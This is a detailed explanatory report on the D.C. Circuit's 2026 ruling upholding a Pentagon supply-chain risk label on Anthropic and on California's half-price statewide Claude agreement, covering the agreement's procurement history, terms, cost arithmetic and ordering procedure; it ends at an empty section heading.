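The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 11 March, Anthropic asked it to suspend the Section 4713 label while the case continued, warning that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Three judges refused on 8 April. In their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. Instead, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of a court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during "an active military conflict".

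The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they scheduled a quick hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on such a matter. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

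Anthropic had meanwhile asked the Pentagon to reconsider the label, and on 4 June it told the court that it had received the government's decision. The Pentagon evidently kept the label, because Anthropic soon asked the judges to combine the case with a second petition. The judges agreed on 24 June, five days before Newsom's announcement, and set deadlines for further written arguments that ran into August.

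The D.C. Circuit upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution.

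The result depended largely on whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, and that an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries could not qualify. The majority disagreed, writing that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It read "manipulate" in the definition to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean decline to allow something. Under that reading, a supplier that controls how its product works, and so prevents the Pentagon from using it in some lawful way, can be a risk even if it acts openly and in good faith.

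Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation and reached the opposite conclusion. She read the act as covering "nefarious actors" who use deception to commit deliberately subversive acts, and found support in its legislative history. She also warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a supply-chain risk. Many software licences limit what the customer may do, so this could include a lot of companies.

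Both readings have some support in the text. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe bad faith, and a reader would normally take "otherwise manipulate" to mean more of the same. But the list also includes "extract data", which a company could do without malice. Henderson's warning about ordinary contractors seems harder to answer, because Congress created a special power to exclude suppliers quickly, and it would hardly be special if a disagreement over licence terms could trigger it.

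The majority also gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement than Lin had, citing the need for "more deference" on national security. Lin had accepted that the government deserved deference, but found nothing in the evidence that warranted it. The courts were applying different statutes, so their rulings on the labels can both stand, but they disagree on the constitutional question. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in a decision Hegseth made on the same day in the same dispute.

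CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, complained that the ruling turned a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. It also objects that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 act normally requires. The act allows a shorter procedure for urgent national security reasons, but Anthropic disputes that there were any.

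The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the September ruling and the label remain in place.

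### What was in force on 29 June 2026

When Newsom announced California's agreement, Lin's injunction was just over three months old and the D.C. Circuit was still receiving written arguments.

| Measure | What it prohibited | In force on 29 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive of 27 February | Federal agencies using any Anthropic technology | No, because of Lin's injunction |
| Hegseth's directive of 27 February | Military contractors, suppliers and partners doing any business with Anthropic | No, because of Lin's injunction |
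| Section 3252 label | Anthropic supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | No, because of Lin's injunction |
| Section 4713 label | Anthropic supplying technology in Pentagon purchases covered by the 2018 act, directly or as a subcontractor | Yes |

A Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was still in legal effect on the day California made Claude available to all its agencies, although civilian federal agencies were free to use Claude. Press coverage of the California agreement could easily leave a different impression. The Next Web, for instance, reported that a federal judge had blocked the Pentagon's designation, without mentioning that a second designation had survived.

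### Whether the label binds California

The surviving label almost certainly does not stop a California department from buying Claude. Hegseth used the 2018 act to control what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors supply to it. A state motor vehicle office that orders Claude with state money is neither the Pentagon nor one of its contractors. Even without the injunction, Trump's directive would not have applied to the state, because he addressed it to federal agencies.

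Hegseth's directive was the only measure that might have applied to California. It barred the military's "partners", as well as its contractors, from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, "partners" could have included California, because state governments do business with the military in many ways. But Lin had blocked the directive before the state signed its agreement, and the government later conceded that the ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyer told Lin at a hearing on 30 July that Hegseth had no authority beyond the purchases covered by Section 3252.

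California could still have followed the federal label in its own purchasing. However, Newsday reported that Newsom had ordered the state in March to review such labels and decide for itself. Chris Given, the director of CDT, said the label "just didn't come up" in the negotiations.

Federal funding does not generally bring a state's software purchases under the label. The federal government partly pays for California's Medicaid programme, but when a state spends a federal grant on software, the state is still the buyer, and the label covers the Pentagon's purchases. A federal agency could try to prohibit Claude in the conditions of a grant, but it would need separate legal authority. While Lin's injunction was in force, the agencies she had named also could not do anything to further Trump's directive, which would seem to include writing a grant condition for that purpose. Money from the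 Pentagon itself might be treated differently, because the Pentagon can set terms for the work it funds.

The California Military Department is a harder case because it is a state agency under the governor but includes the California National Guard, which trains with federal money and often works on Pentagon computer systems. The order to remove Anthropic's products covered all Pentagon systems and networks. A Guard officer on one of those networks presumably could not use Claude, even at the state's negotiated price, though an employee handling state business on a state computer probably could. The department would have to determine who owns each of its systems before it bought any seats.

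Companies that work for both the state and the Pentagon have to separate the two kinds of work. In the California case, the Justice Department gave assurances that Pentagon contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The department also said they could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. A consulting firm could therefore use Claude for a tool it builds for a California department while keeping Claude out of its military contracts.

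But the government gave these assurances about Section 3252, and the surviving label rests on Section 4713, so a cautious company may not want to rely on them. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some of the label's effect may come from companies avoiding Claude even where they could legally use it. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many worried about the repercussions of being associated with the company.

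The label could also affect California's public universities, because a university that does research for the Pentagon is a defence contractor. It could buy Claude at the state's price for its admissions office and still have to keep it out of a military research project.

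## How California negotiated the agreement, December 2025 to June 2026

CDT asked AI companies for proposals on 12 December 2025, eleven weeks before Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Newsom signed an order on AI purchasing in March 2026. Press accounts have described the Claude agreement as a result of that order and as a rebuke to the Trump administration. Neither the order nor the label can explain why the state started looking for suppliers, because it had already done so, but both could have influenced what happened next.

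| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | Newsom tells CDT to develop shared technology contracts |
| 12 December 2025 | CDT invites AI companies to negotiate |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk label |
| 30 March 2026 | Newsom signs the order on AI purchasing |
| 31 March 2026 | Companies' proposals are due |
| 29 June 2026 | Newsom announces the Claude agreement |
| 28 July 2026 | Recommendations under the March order are due |

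### Invitation to negotiate 37485

CDT used an invitation to negotiate, in which the state looks for qualified companies and then bargains with them over price and terms instead of choosing among sealed bids. The state does not have to settle every detail in advance, which suits AI assistants because they change every few months and suppliers price them in different ways. The disadvantage is that outsiders have more trouble finding out why a company won. A losing company or a journalist can later compare sealed bids, but a negotiated contract depends partly on conversations.

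BidPulsar, a website that tracks public contracts, has a copy of the state's own description of what it wanted, *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). CDT wanted AI tools for large organisations with "prenegotiated discounts", and it would look for the best overall security and cost. It wanted suppliers to offer bundles, each designed for a business purpose such as making operations more efficient or improving data security, rather than a traditional contract that lists individual products. The per-seat discount that Newsom announced in June looks closer to a traditional contract.

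The California Department of Technology (CDT) wrote that it would work with the selected "Proposer(s)", which left it free to choose one company or several. Anthropic was therefore not necessarily competing to be the state's only supplier. CDT's online catalogue lists six suppliers of general productivity tools under its statewide contracts, though some may have been added through a different process.

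According to a summary by Starbridge (2025), another site that tracks public contracts, a supplier had to meet requirements on security and on data residency, which means where a customer's data is kept. Without a residency rule, a company with data centres in several countries could store what employees paste into an assistant in any of them. The rule could also affect the price, because Anthropic normally charges extra for processing inside the United States.

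Suppliers also had to show that other customers had already used their product. This was a big change from the one-dollar trials of 2024, when the state deliberately tested unproven ideas. The condition makes sense because departments that order from a shared contract usually want something that already works, but it also favours established companies over new ones.

CDT expected the contracts to last three years, with two optional one-year extensions. On that schedule, a contract that began in June 2026 would run until mid-2029, or mid-2031 with both extensions. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the contract would fall under the next governor.

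### Ten weeks of extensions

Companies originally had until 10 a.m. on 20 January 2026 to submit their proposals. CDT then issued six amendments in five weeks, which the state's notice lists in another copy, BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025):

- On 29 December CDT extended the timetable. Four days later it replaced that amendment entirely.
- On 6 January it restored the original version of an attachment called "Productive Use Requirements". This was probably the condition about earlier customers, which CDT had apparently changed and then changed back.
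- On 20 January, the day proposals had first been due, it extended the timetable again. It did so once more on 28 January.
- On 2 February it published its answers to suppliers' questions, updated the technical requirements and extended the dates a further time.

The final deadline was 31 March, ten weeks later than planned. CDT said only that it was extending the dates "for time". The likely reason is that suppliers had a lot of questions and CDT was still revising its requirements.

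The Pentagon dispute is a poor explanation for the delay. BidPulsar's copy of the notice shows 33 days left until the 31 March deadline, so it dates from about 26 February, the day before Hegseth announced the label. CDT probably set that deadline on 2 February, when it made the last listed extension.

The state had 90 days between the deadline and Newsom's announcement to evaluate the proposals, negotiate with Anthropic and finish the contract. Neither the governor's office nor CDT described the negotiations when they announced the result. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* reported that the state had "negotiated a contract", which is consistent with the procedure but adds little detail.

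There is good evidence, however, that the agreement came from the December invitation. CDT had invited proposals specifically for SITeS contracts, and Claude became available through SITeS. The California Governor's Office also reused a phrase from the invitation in June, when it described the SITeS portal as organised around uses such as "improving operational efficiency, enhancing data security, and optimizing state worker experience".

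### The order of 30 March 2026

The day before the proposals were due, Newsom signed a new order on how the state buys and uses AI. In the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), he gave DGS and CDT 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. A company would "attest to and explain" its policies and safeguards against misuse of its technology. The certifications would cover at least these subjects:

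- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent
- models that show harmful bias, or that have no governance to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting, and protection from unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance

The order has limited legal force. Newsom asked for recommendations, not certifications. He wrote that the state "may" use the certifications in its contracting, and only where existing purchasing law allows it. *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "legally modest in its ambition." *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, noted that Newsom had not told agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce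 it in court, so a company or advocacy group could not sue if the departments missed their deadline.

Newsom's March order asked the two departments only to propose new standards and certifications, but some descriptions made it sound much stronger. Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* said AI companies had to meet the standard or lose access to the California market, although no standard existed yet. Even the California Department of Technology's own summary, in *Executive orders related to IT*, says the two departments must "develop" new standards and certifications. A certification of this kind would mostly rely on what a company wrote about itself. SB 53 also relies on companies' own accounts, but it has penalties and the March order does not.

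A separate instruction could eventually have more effect. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to recommend, by the same date, whether to change the state's rules for suspending contractors or making them ineligible. The aim was to avoid contracts with companies "judicially determined" to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Under such a rule, a company could lose all its state business, but only after a court had ruled against it.

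### Reviewing federal designations

Newsom also ordered CDT's chief information security officer to review "any new designations" in which the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds a label unjustified, DGS and CDT must tell departments how they can "continue to easily procure" from the company. The officer may also review other changes in federal purchasing and recommend a response. The order sets no deadlines for these steps.

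Newsday connected the order to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the timing supports the connection. Newsom signed it less than a month after Hegseth formally applied the label and four days after Judge Lin's injunction. In its press release on the order, the California Governor's Office criticised the Trump administration for "recent contracting missteps" and for trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights. The office did not name Anthropic, but few other companies fit the description.

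This review had less legal effect than the Bloomberg Government commentary suggested. The commentary called it the most consequential part of the order and a "quiet inversion of federal supply chain power", because California could bypass a federal designation. But the Pentagon's label almost certainly did not bind state departments, so California did not need permission to bypass it. Guidance from the state's own security chief could still have a practical effect. A cautious purchasing officer who has read that the federal government considers Anthropic a security risk may hesitate to order Claude even if no law prevents it, and the guidance would make the order easier to defend.

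It is also unclear whether the clause applied to Anthropic. Hegseth had signed the label on 3 March, so it was no longer new when Newsom signed his order. On a strict reading, the security officer had to review only later designations. The clause could also be read to cover a label still in dispute, or to count the Pentagon's decision in early June on whether to keep the label as a new designation. Neither the governor's announcement in June nor CDT's longer account in July mentions a review of the Anthropic label.

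### What the order had produced by June, and since

Newsom announced the Claude agreement 91 days into the 120 allowed for the recommendations on certifications. The state had not yet adopted any of the new certification standards, so Anthropic could not have qualified for its contract by meeting them. CDT may have asked the company similar questions during the negotiations, but it would have done so under its existing AI purchasing rules.

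The order also required state agencies, by the same deadline, to publish guidance on watermarking AI-generated images and video, expand training, and build a trial website or app that would organise government services around events in people's lives, such as finding a job or recovering from a disaster. They also had to publish a toolkit to help departments collect and keep less personal data. The state's data programme has put a toolkit of this kind online, CalData's *Data minimization and privacy toolkit*, with sections on basic concepts and on finding and removing data a department does not need.

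The certifications are harder to trace. The departments had to send their recommendations to Newsom and did not have to publish anything, so they may have met the deadline without the public hearing about it. But a later order suggests that the work had not led to much by September. In the preamble to the California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom listed what his administration had achieved under the 2023 AI order, including guidelines, reports and pilot projects. For the March order, he listed only what he had directed the administration to do. If California had adopted new certifications by then, he would have had an obvious reason to mention them.

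### Whether the March order led to the agreement

The Next Web called the Claude agreement "the first major commercial agreement to emerge from that framework", referring to the March order. It also reported that the order "required" companies to demonstrate responsible policies, but companies were not yet required to do so.

The California Department of Technology (CDT) credits a different order, N-30-25, the efficiency order of July 2025. CDT wrote in its 29 June notice to departments that it was acting under that order, and it gave the same explanation in its more detailed instructions for SITeS purchases. Those instructions list the 2023 and 2025 orders among their references but omit the March order. CDT had little reason to slant the history in these routine documents, which were written to tell departments which rules apply. The dates also fit CDT's explanation, since a company that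 met the 31 March deadline had at most a day to take the March order into account.

The Next Web's claim has some support. In March, Newsom told agencies, among other tasks, to "facilitate employee access to vetted GenAI tools for general use cases" within 120 days. The Claude agreement fits that task well, and Anthropic's free training fits his instruction to expand training through industry partnerships. After ten weeks of extensions, the governor's deadline could well have encouraged CDT to finish, so the March order may have sped up the agreement even though it did not create the plan. But Newsom told the agencies to provide access under procedures in the Budget Act of 2025, which suggests that he was building on existing arrangements.

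The governor's announcement does little to settle which of these accounts is right. Under the headline, it says the partnership builds on his orders "on generative artificial intelligence and government efficiencies", which points mainly to the orders from 2023 and 2025. The March order appears only in the last paragraph, in a sentence that begins "it supplements". The "it" could mean the Claude agreement or a May order on AI and jobs, which the previous paragraph discusses.

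The July 2025 order is a much more likely origin for the agreement, though it may have given official backing to something CDT's staff already wanted. Only two weeks after Newsom signed it, the staff were telling departments about central contracts with AI companies that would require just a purchase order.

### Whether the agreement was aimed at Washington

Many journalists described the agreement as part of the conflict between Newsom and Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* said it came at "a politically charged moment", and The Next Web described a "widening gap" between Sacramento and Washington on AI policy. This is a fair description of the two governments' policies, since within four months the federal government had tried to exclude Anthropic from its purchases and California had agreed to a discount with the company.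 It is harder to tell whether California made the agreement because of the federal label.

Chris Given told Politico that the label "just didn't come up" during the negotiations. This is plausible, because the two sides had no legal problem to solve and had prices, security and data terms to discuss. Given also gave an ordinary reason for the agreement. In the opening of the Politico story, which Techmeme's *California strikes a deal with Anthropic to expand the use of Claude* reproduced, he said that moving departments' existing use of Claude to the new contract was "very much our intent". A state that already pays for a product in several places has good reason to want one cheaper contract, whatever the Pentagon thinks of the supplier.

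But the remark about the label is weak evidence by itself. Given had an interest in making it, because a losing supplier could complain if the state had chosen a winner for political reasons. Given also did not become director of CDT until a month after the proposals were due, and may not have followed all of the earlier process. And the remark covers only the talks with Anthropic, not what Newsom's advisers said to one another about the company or about when and how to announce the agreement.

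The June announcement is some evidence that the agreement was not a deliberate act of defiance. Newsom had attacked the Trump administration repeatedly in the March press release, so he was clearly willing to use AI purchasing to criticize it. The agreement gave him a far better opportunity three months later, but his office did not mention the Pentagon, the label or Trump. Neither did the California Department of Technology in its account of 8 July, where Given talked about getting new tools "fast and for the best price". Newsom may have expected journalists to draw the contrast with the administration for him. The Next Web noted that he was widely expected to run for president in 2028, which gives him a motive to welcome that contrast but doesn't show that he chose Anthropic to create it.

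The public evidence is weakest on why Claude came first. Anthropic may have offered the best terms, or finished negotiating before the other companies. State departments already used Claude, which could have made the work easier. Someone in the governor's office may also have liked the idea of starting with the company Trump had tried to ban. The dates and press releases can't distinguish between these explanations, but CDT's evaluations of the proposals, its notes from the negotiations and its correspondence with the governor's office could help.

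The label could also have made Anthropic more eager for a deal, but a half-price offer is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic feared large losses from the dispute, so a public endorsement from its home state would have been especially valuable. It might have accepted a lower price to get one, even if the dispute never came up in the talks. But OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms and had no such label, also offered California 50% off in December, in its case on usage.

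## The terms announced on 29 June 2026

Anthropic offered California half-price Claude seats, free training, and advice from its developers on how agencies can fit Claude into their work. Local governments get the same offer. Neither Newsom's office nor CDT announced anything the state had promised in return, such as a minimum order or a pledge not to buy from competitors. CDT could hardly have promised a volume of orders, because departments don't have to use the contract.

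The contract contains the binding terms. The public announcements summarize them, and differ from one another in ways that affect what the discount is worth. In its purchasing procedure, the California Department of Technology tells public bodies to read each supplier's contract and user instructions before they order. It posts both on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website.

### Training and technical help

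The free help is the vaguest part of the offer. Officials did not announce how many hours of training a department gets, or whether a department with ten seats gets as much as one with a thousand. Newsom's office wrote in June that the discount came "coupled with" the help, and used "bundled with" when it restated the terms on 12 August (California Governor's Office, 2026). Both phrases suggest that a department has to buy seats before Anthropic will train anyone, though neither document makes this a condition.

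The June announcement described the terms for local governments only as "the same discounted offer", which could have meant the price alone. On 8 July, the California Department of Technology clarified that cities and counties get the same price along with free training, technical assistance and "implementation support". The last of these presumably means help setting up accounts and connecting Claude to the systems an office already uses.

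The training adds to the more than 20 AI courses that, according to the California Governor's Office, the administration had developed for state workers since 2023. Anthropic can teach its own product in more detail than a general course would, and employers often neglect training. In a survey of hourly workers earning up to $25 an hour, PYMNTS found that 37% had an employer who had introduced new automation or AI tools in the past year, and nearly 60% said they had received no training on the technology. Those workers are not typical of state office staff, so the figure is only a rough guide to what California's departments would have done without Anthropic's help.

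Developers' time is probably scarcer than training. Anthropic can record a course once and show it to everyone, but an engineer who is studying how one department processes its forms cannot help another at the same time. More than 150 state departments, 58 counties and several hundred cities are entitled to ask for help, so Anthropic will have to choose where to send people. It has a commercial reason to choose the departments likely to use Claude most, because finding new uses for Claude also brings in usage fees.

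Some other statements about the agreement are probably not terms of it. Newsom's office and CDT both said that AI should help state workers, not replace them, but neither described a clause that would stop a department from cutting jobs after it buys Claude. StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy, and that the state will evaluate deployments case by case under its AI policies. Those duties come from the state's existing rules and would apply to any assistant a department bought.

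### Who is covered

Newsom's office named state agencies, cities and counties as eligible. The California Department of Technology's procedure is broader and lets "state entities and local government agencies" order, so the half-price offer also extends to bodies outside the governor's control, such as the State Controller. The department's definition of state entities covers public universities, which on a plain reading includes the University of California and the community colleges as well as the California State University.

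The contract probably doesn't cover every use a university might want. CDT designed the SITeS contracts for office work, and Newsom's office presented the offer as a benefit for state workers. A campus could license Claude for its admissions staff, but it may not be able to buy 20,000 discounted seats for students.

The offer also seems to cover local governments other than cities and counties. Newsom's office wrote that it was for local governments "including" those two, so water, fire and school districts probably qualify, subject to the contract's user instructions.

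It is less clear whether the courts and the Legislature are included. CDT's definition covers every state "office, officer, department, division, bureau, board, and commission" but does not mention the courts or the Legislature.

The list does not include federal offices in California, or private companies and charities, even those that run programmes for the state. The offer also does not cover individuals, so an employee can't order a seat. In August the governor's office called Claude the first AI productivity tool "available to all state employees", which is looser than its June wording about agencies. But someone whose department has not bought Claude gets nothing from the agreement, and someone with a personal subscription still pays the full price.

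Existing customers do not seem to get the discount automatically. Chris Given expected them to switch to the new contract, which implies they have to place a new order. This could be awkward for a body with years left on its own contract, such as Orange County, whose contract runs until 31 July 2028, according to Govly's *Claude 3 AI Software Licenses*. The county could presumably buy extra seats through the state, but whether it could move its current ones depends on what it agreed with Anthropic in 2025.

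### Who pays, and what happens if a department declines

Each department pays for its own seats and usage. CDT wrote that departments may "purchase" Claude, and neither it nor Newsom's office mentioned a central fund for this. California's budget year begins on 1 July, two days after the announcement, so most departments had planned their 2026–27 spending before they knew the price. A department that wanted Claude straight away would have had to take the money from something else, unless it could drop an AI tool it was already paying for.

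A department that declines the offer does not get the discount or the free help, but it can still get an AI assistant through the routes described in the California Department of Technology's *Tech Alert* of July 2025, such as a cloud contract. The state also sells departments its own assistant, Poppy, which state workers designed for their colleagues with some help from Claude.

The California Department of Technology (2026) charges departments $8 per user per month for Poppy. This includes a usage allowance that each department shares among its users, and departments pay extra for usage above it. Departments new to Poppy can try it free for a month with up to 50 users. At half of Anthropic's current list price, a Claude seat would cost $10 a month with no usage included. Poppy is likely to be cheaper for staff who only want an occasional summary or draft, but Claude can do things, such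 as longer coding work, that may be worth the higher price.

### What "half price" applies to

On 29 June, Newsom's office described "a 50% discounted price per seat". Nine days later, CDT wrote only that departments could purchase Claude at a 50% discount, and in August Newsom's office also left out "per seat". StateScoop reported half price on Anthropic's "tools". Someone who read only the later accounts could easily conclude that the whole bill falls by half.

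The discount most likely covers only seats, not usage. The June wording is the most specific, and officials had no reason to add "per seat" if the discount also covered usage. A usage discount would have been worth far more to large departments, so Newsom would have had a strong reason to announce it. Later statements that omit "per seat" are more likely to be shorthand than a change in the deal.

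Anthropic sometimes reduces the price of usage. *Claude Enterprise, now available self-serve* (2026) invited large customers to contact Anthropic's sales team about "tiered incentives on usage commitments", meaning lower rates for customers who promise to use a certain amount. CDT could not easily make that promise for departments that are free to buy nothing. This makes an unannounced usage discount from Anthropic less likely, but the argument isn't conclusive, since OpenAI later gave California half off usage. The contract would show whether there is a discount.

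The announcements also do not name the plan the discount covers. It is probably Enterprise, because Anthropic limits its Team plan to 150 seats and many state departments are much larger. If the discount applied to Team seats, which include usage, a small city with a dozen staff could get Claude for about $10 a person each month with little else to pay. On the Enterprise plan, the city would also pay for usage, and it could buy seats only if the state had negotiated a lower minimum.

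If only the seat fee falls, the saving can be written as a simple formula. Let P be the list price of a seat per month and U the usage fees for the person who holds it. The full bill is P + U, and the discount removes half of P, so the share saved is:

0.5P / (P + U)

The saving is 50% with no usage, 25% when usage costs as much as the seat, and 10% when usage costs four times as much.

A department with 500 users would pay the following amounts at the list price of $20 a seat, which Morph, an AI software company, confirmed on 9 November 2026. The first two usage levels are illustrative. The third is the midpoint of a range that Morph attributes to Anthropic's documentation for the average developer's spending on Claude Code, $150 to $250 a month.

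| Usage per person per month | Yearly bill at full price | Yearly bill with half-price seats | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (light) | $240,000 | $180,000 | 25% |
| $80 (heavy) | $600,000 | $540,000 | 10% |
| $200 (programmers) | $1,320,000 | $1,260,000 | 4.5% |

The department saves $60,000 a year in every row because it has 500 seats in each. If the discount also covered usage, the department would save $300,000 a year with heavy users at $80 a month.

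Real departments have a mix of users. Suppose 450 of the 500 are office staff who each use $20 a month and the other 50 are programmers who each use $200. The bill before the discount is $348,000 a year, and the discount saves about 17%. The 50 programmers account for more than half of the usage fees, so a manager who wants to control costs would do better to watch their usage than to negotiate over seats.

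Anthropic adds 10% to usage fees for processing inside the United States, which could cancel much of the saving. At $80 of monthly usage per person, the surcharge is $8, against a saving of $10 on the seat. Above $100 of usage, the department pays more than a customer with neither the discount nor US-only processing. CDT's data-residency requirements make the surcharge a realistic possibility, although California may have negotiated it away.

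Some of the uses that Newsom's office promoted probably gain little from a per-seat discount. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, for example, use Claude to scan the state's software for security flaws and repair them. A small team doing this work can run up large usage fees because the model has to read a great deal of code. Credits from an Anthropic programme separate from the half-price agreement may cover some of it. StateScoop reported that Anthropic launched the $15 million cyber defence programme in June to give state, local and tribal governments credits for Claude, and that California and Texas were the first states to join. Those credits could be worth more to a security team than cheaper seats.

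Departments also risk paying for seats they don't use. On the plan's standard terms, Anthropic bills for a year of seats in advance, and customers who sign up online cannot remove seats during the year. If a department bought 500 seats and 200 people never opened Claude, it would waste $24,000 a year even at half price. It could start with fewer seats, since Anthropic lets customers add more at any time and charges only for the rest of the year.

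### What officials did not announce

The governor's office and CDT left out several terms that a buyer would normally want to know. Later public statements have supplied few of them, although other documents give some idea of what they are likely to be.

The announced terms included no total value. There may not be one, since the state pays nothing until departments order. An official estimate of likely orders would still have been useful, and CDT had some basis for making one because it knew departments already used Claude.

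They also did not include the number of seats ordered or guaranteed. The August statement repeated the examples from June, including the motor vehicle and health care departments, without reporting how many of their employees had Claude. Until the state publishes orders or user counts, nobody outside government can calculate what the agreement has cost or saved.

Officials also did not announce how long the contract lasts. CDT had planned for three years with optional extensions, but the two sides could have negotiated a different length. The discount could also end before the contract does. For example, a discount limited to the first year would be consistent with everything officials announced.

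The price is unknown both during the discount and after it ends. Officials did not announce the dollar figure that the 50% discount applies to. If the contract fixes the list price at its June level, a department can plan its budget several years ahead. If the discount instead follows Anthropic's list price as it changes, a rise from $20 to $40 would raise California's price per seat to $20, which is what other customers pay now. Anthropic tells its ordinary customers that prices and plans are "subject to change" at its discretion.

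Anthropic has recently changed what an Enterprise seat includes. Until late 2025, according to Runbear, a software company, seats cost more but came with discounted usage. Half off such a seat would have applied to most of a typical user's bill. By 12 February 2026, when Anthropic opened the plan to online buyers, the seat covered access only. Suppliers' proposals to California were due seven weeks later. Anthropic could therefore offer the state a large percentage off seats and give up much less money than the same discount would have cost it a year earlier.

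The data terms are the gap that matters most to the public, because state employees handle tax records, medical files and benefit claims. Newsom's office did not mention what Anthropic may do with the material they enter. Anthropic's standard Enterprise terms give part of the answer:

- Anthropic does not train its models on Enterprise customers' content by default.
- Customers can set how long Anthropic keeps their data and can see logs of what users did.
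- They can hold their own encryption keys and keep processing inside the United States.
- Eligible customers can turn on a version that meets the requirements of HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information, and accept the contract that the law requires.

Several of these protections apply only if the customer chooses them. A department that handles Medicaid records would have to enable the HIPAA version and accept its contract before letting staff paste in a patient's file. The promise about training applies "by default", which leaves room for other arrangements, so a careful department would want that promise in its contract and not just on Anthropic's website.

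California has standard contract language for the same purpose. For example, the California Department of General Services' *State Model Generative AI Special Provisions* require a contractor to give the state reasonable access to security logs. The statewide contract probably includes some version of these protections, because CDT would have needed a good reason to leave them out. But CDT may have negotiated changes, and a department can't tell which without reading the contract.

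### "First-of-its-kind"

Newsom's office called the agreement a "first-of-its-kind partnership" and said Claude was the first AI productivity tool available to all state agencies. The second claim is true only of tools offered through SITeS, a qualification that appears further down the announcement. Departments could already buy AI assistants through CDT's cloud contracts.

Whether the broader claim is true depends on what kind of partnership Newsom's office meant. California was not the first state to arrange with Anthropic for its employees to use Claude. StateScoop reported that Maryland had announced a "similar deal" the year before, under which state employees would use Claude to help reduce child poverty, make housing easier to get and improve public services.

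California's agreement seems to differ from Maryland's, which StateScoop described as starting from particular problems the state wanted to solve. California's sets a price and leaves each department to decide whether to buy Claude and what to use it for. StateScoop did not mention a discount in Maryland or an offer to the state's cities and counties, but its report covers the deal in a single sentence, so the omission is only weak evidence that Maryland had neither.

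In August 2025 GSA (2025) had also announced a federal deal with Anthropic under OneGov, its programme of government-wide discounts. Dario Amodei said the deal would expand access to Claude "across all three branches of government". California was therefore not the first government to negotiate one Claude price for many separate bodies. It may well have been the first state to negotiate a discount that its local governments could use too, which is a narrower claim than the one in Newsom's headline.

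## How a department or city buys Claude under the agreement

To order half-price Claude seats, a state department reads the statewide contract, rates the risk of its planned use and sends an order form to CDT. CDT described the procedure in notice PS-033, and a shorter notice, TA 26-06, opened the contracts to buyers on 29 June 2026. A department can order straight away if it rates its use as low risk, but has to wait for CDT if it rates the risk as moderate or high.

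Buyers order Claude with Form 20A, the California Department of Technology's (CDT's) standard request form for telecommunications and technology. State bodies file it through the CDT procurement office's online intake system, and local governments email it to the contract's administrator. PS-033 sets no deadline for CDT to process orders or review risk assessments, so the time a department saves depends partly on how quickly CDT's staff work.

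### The two risk forms

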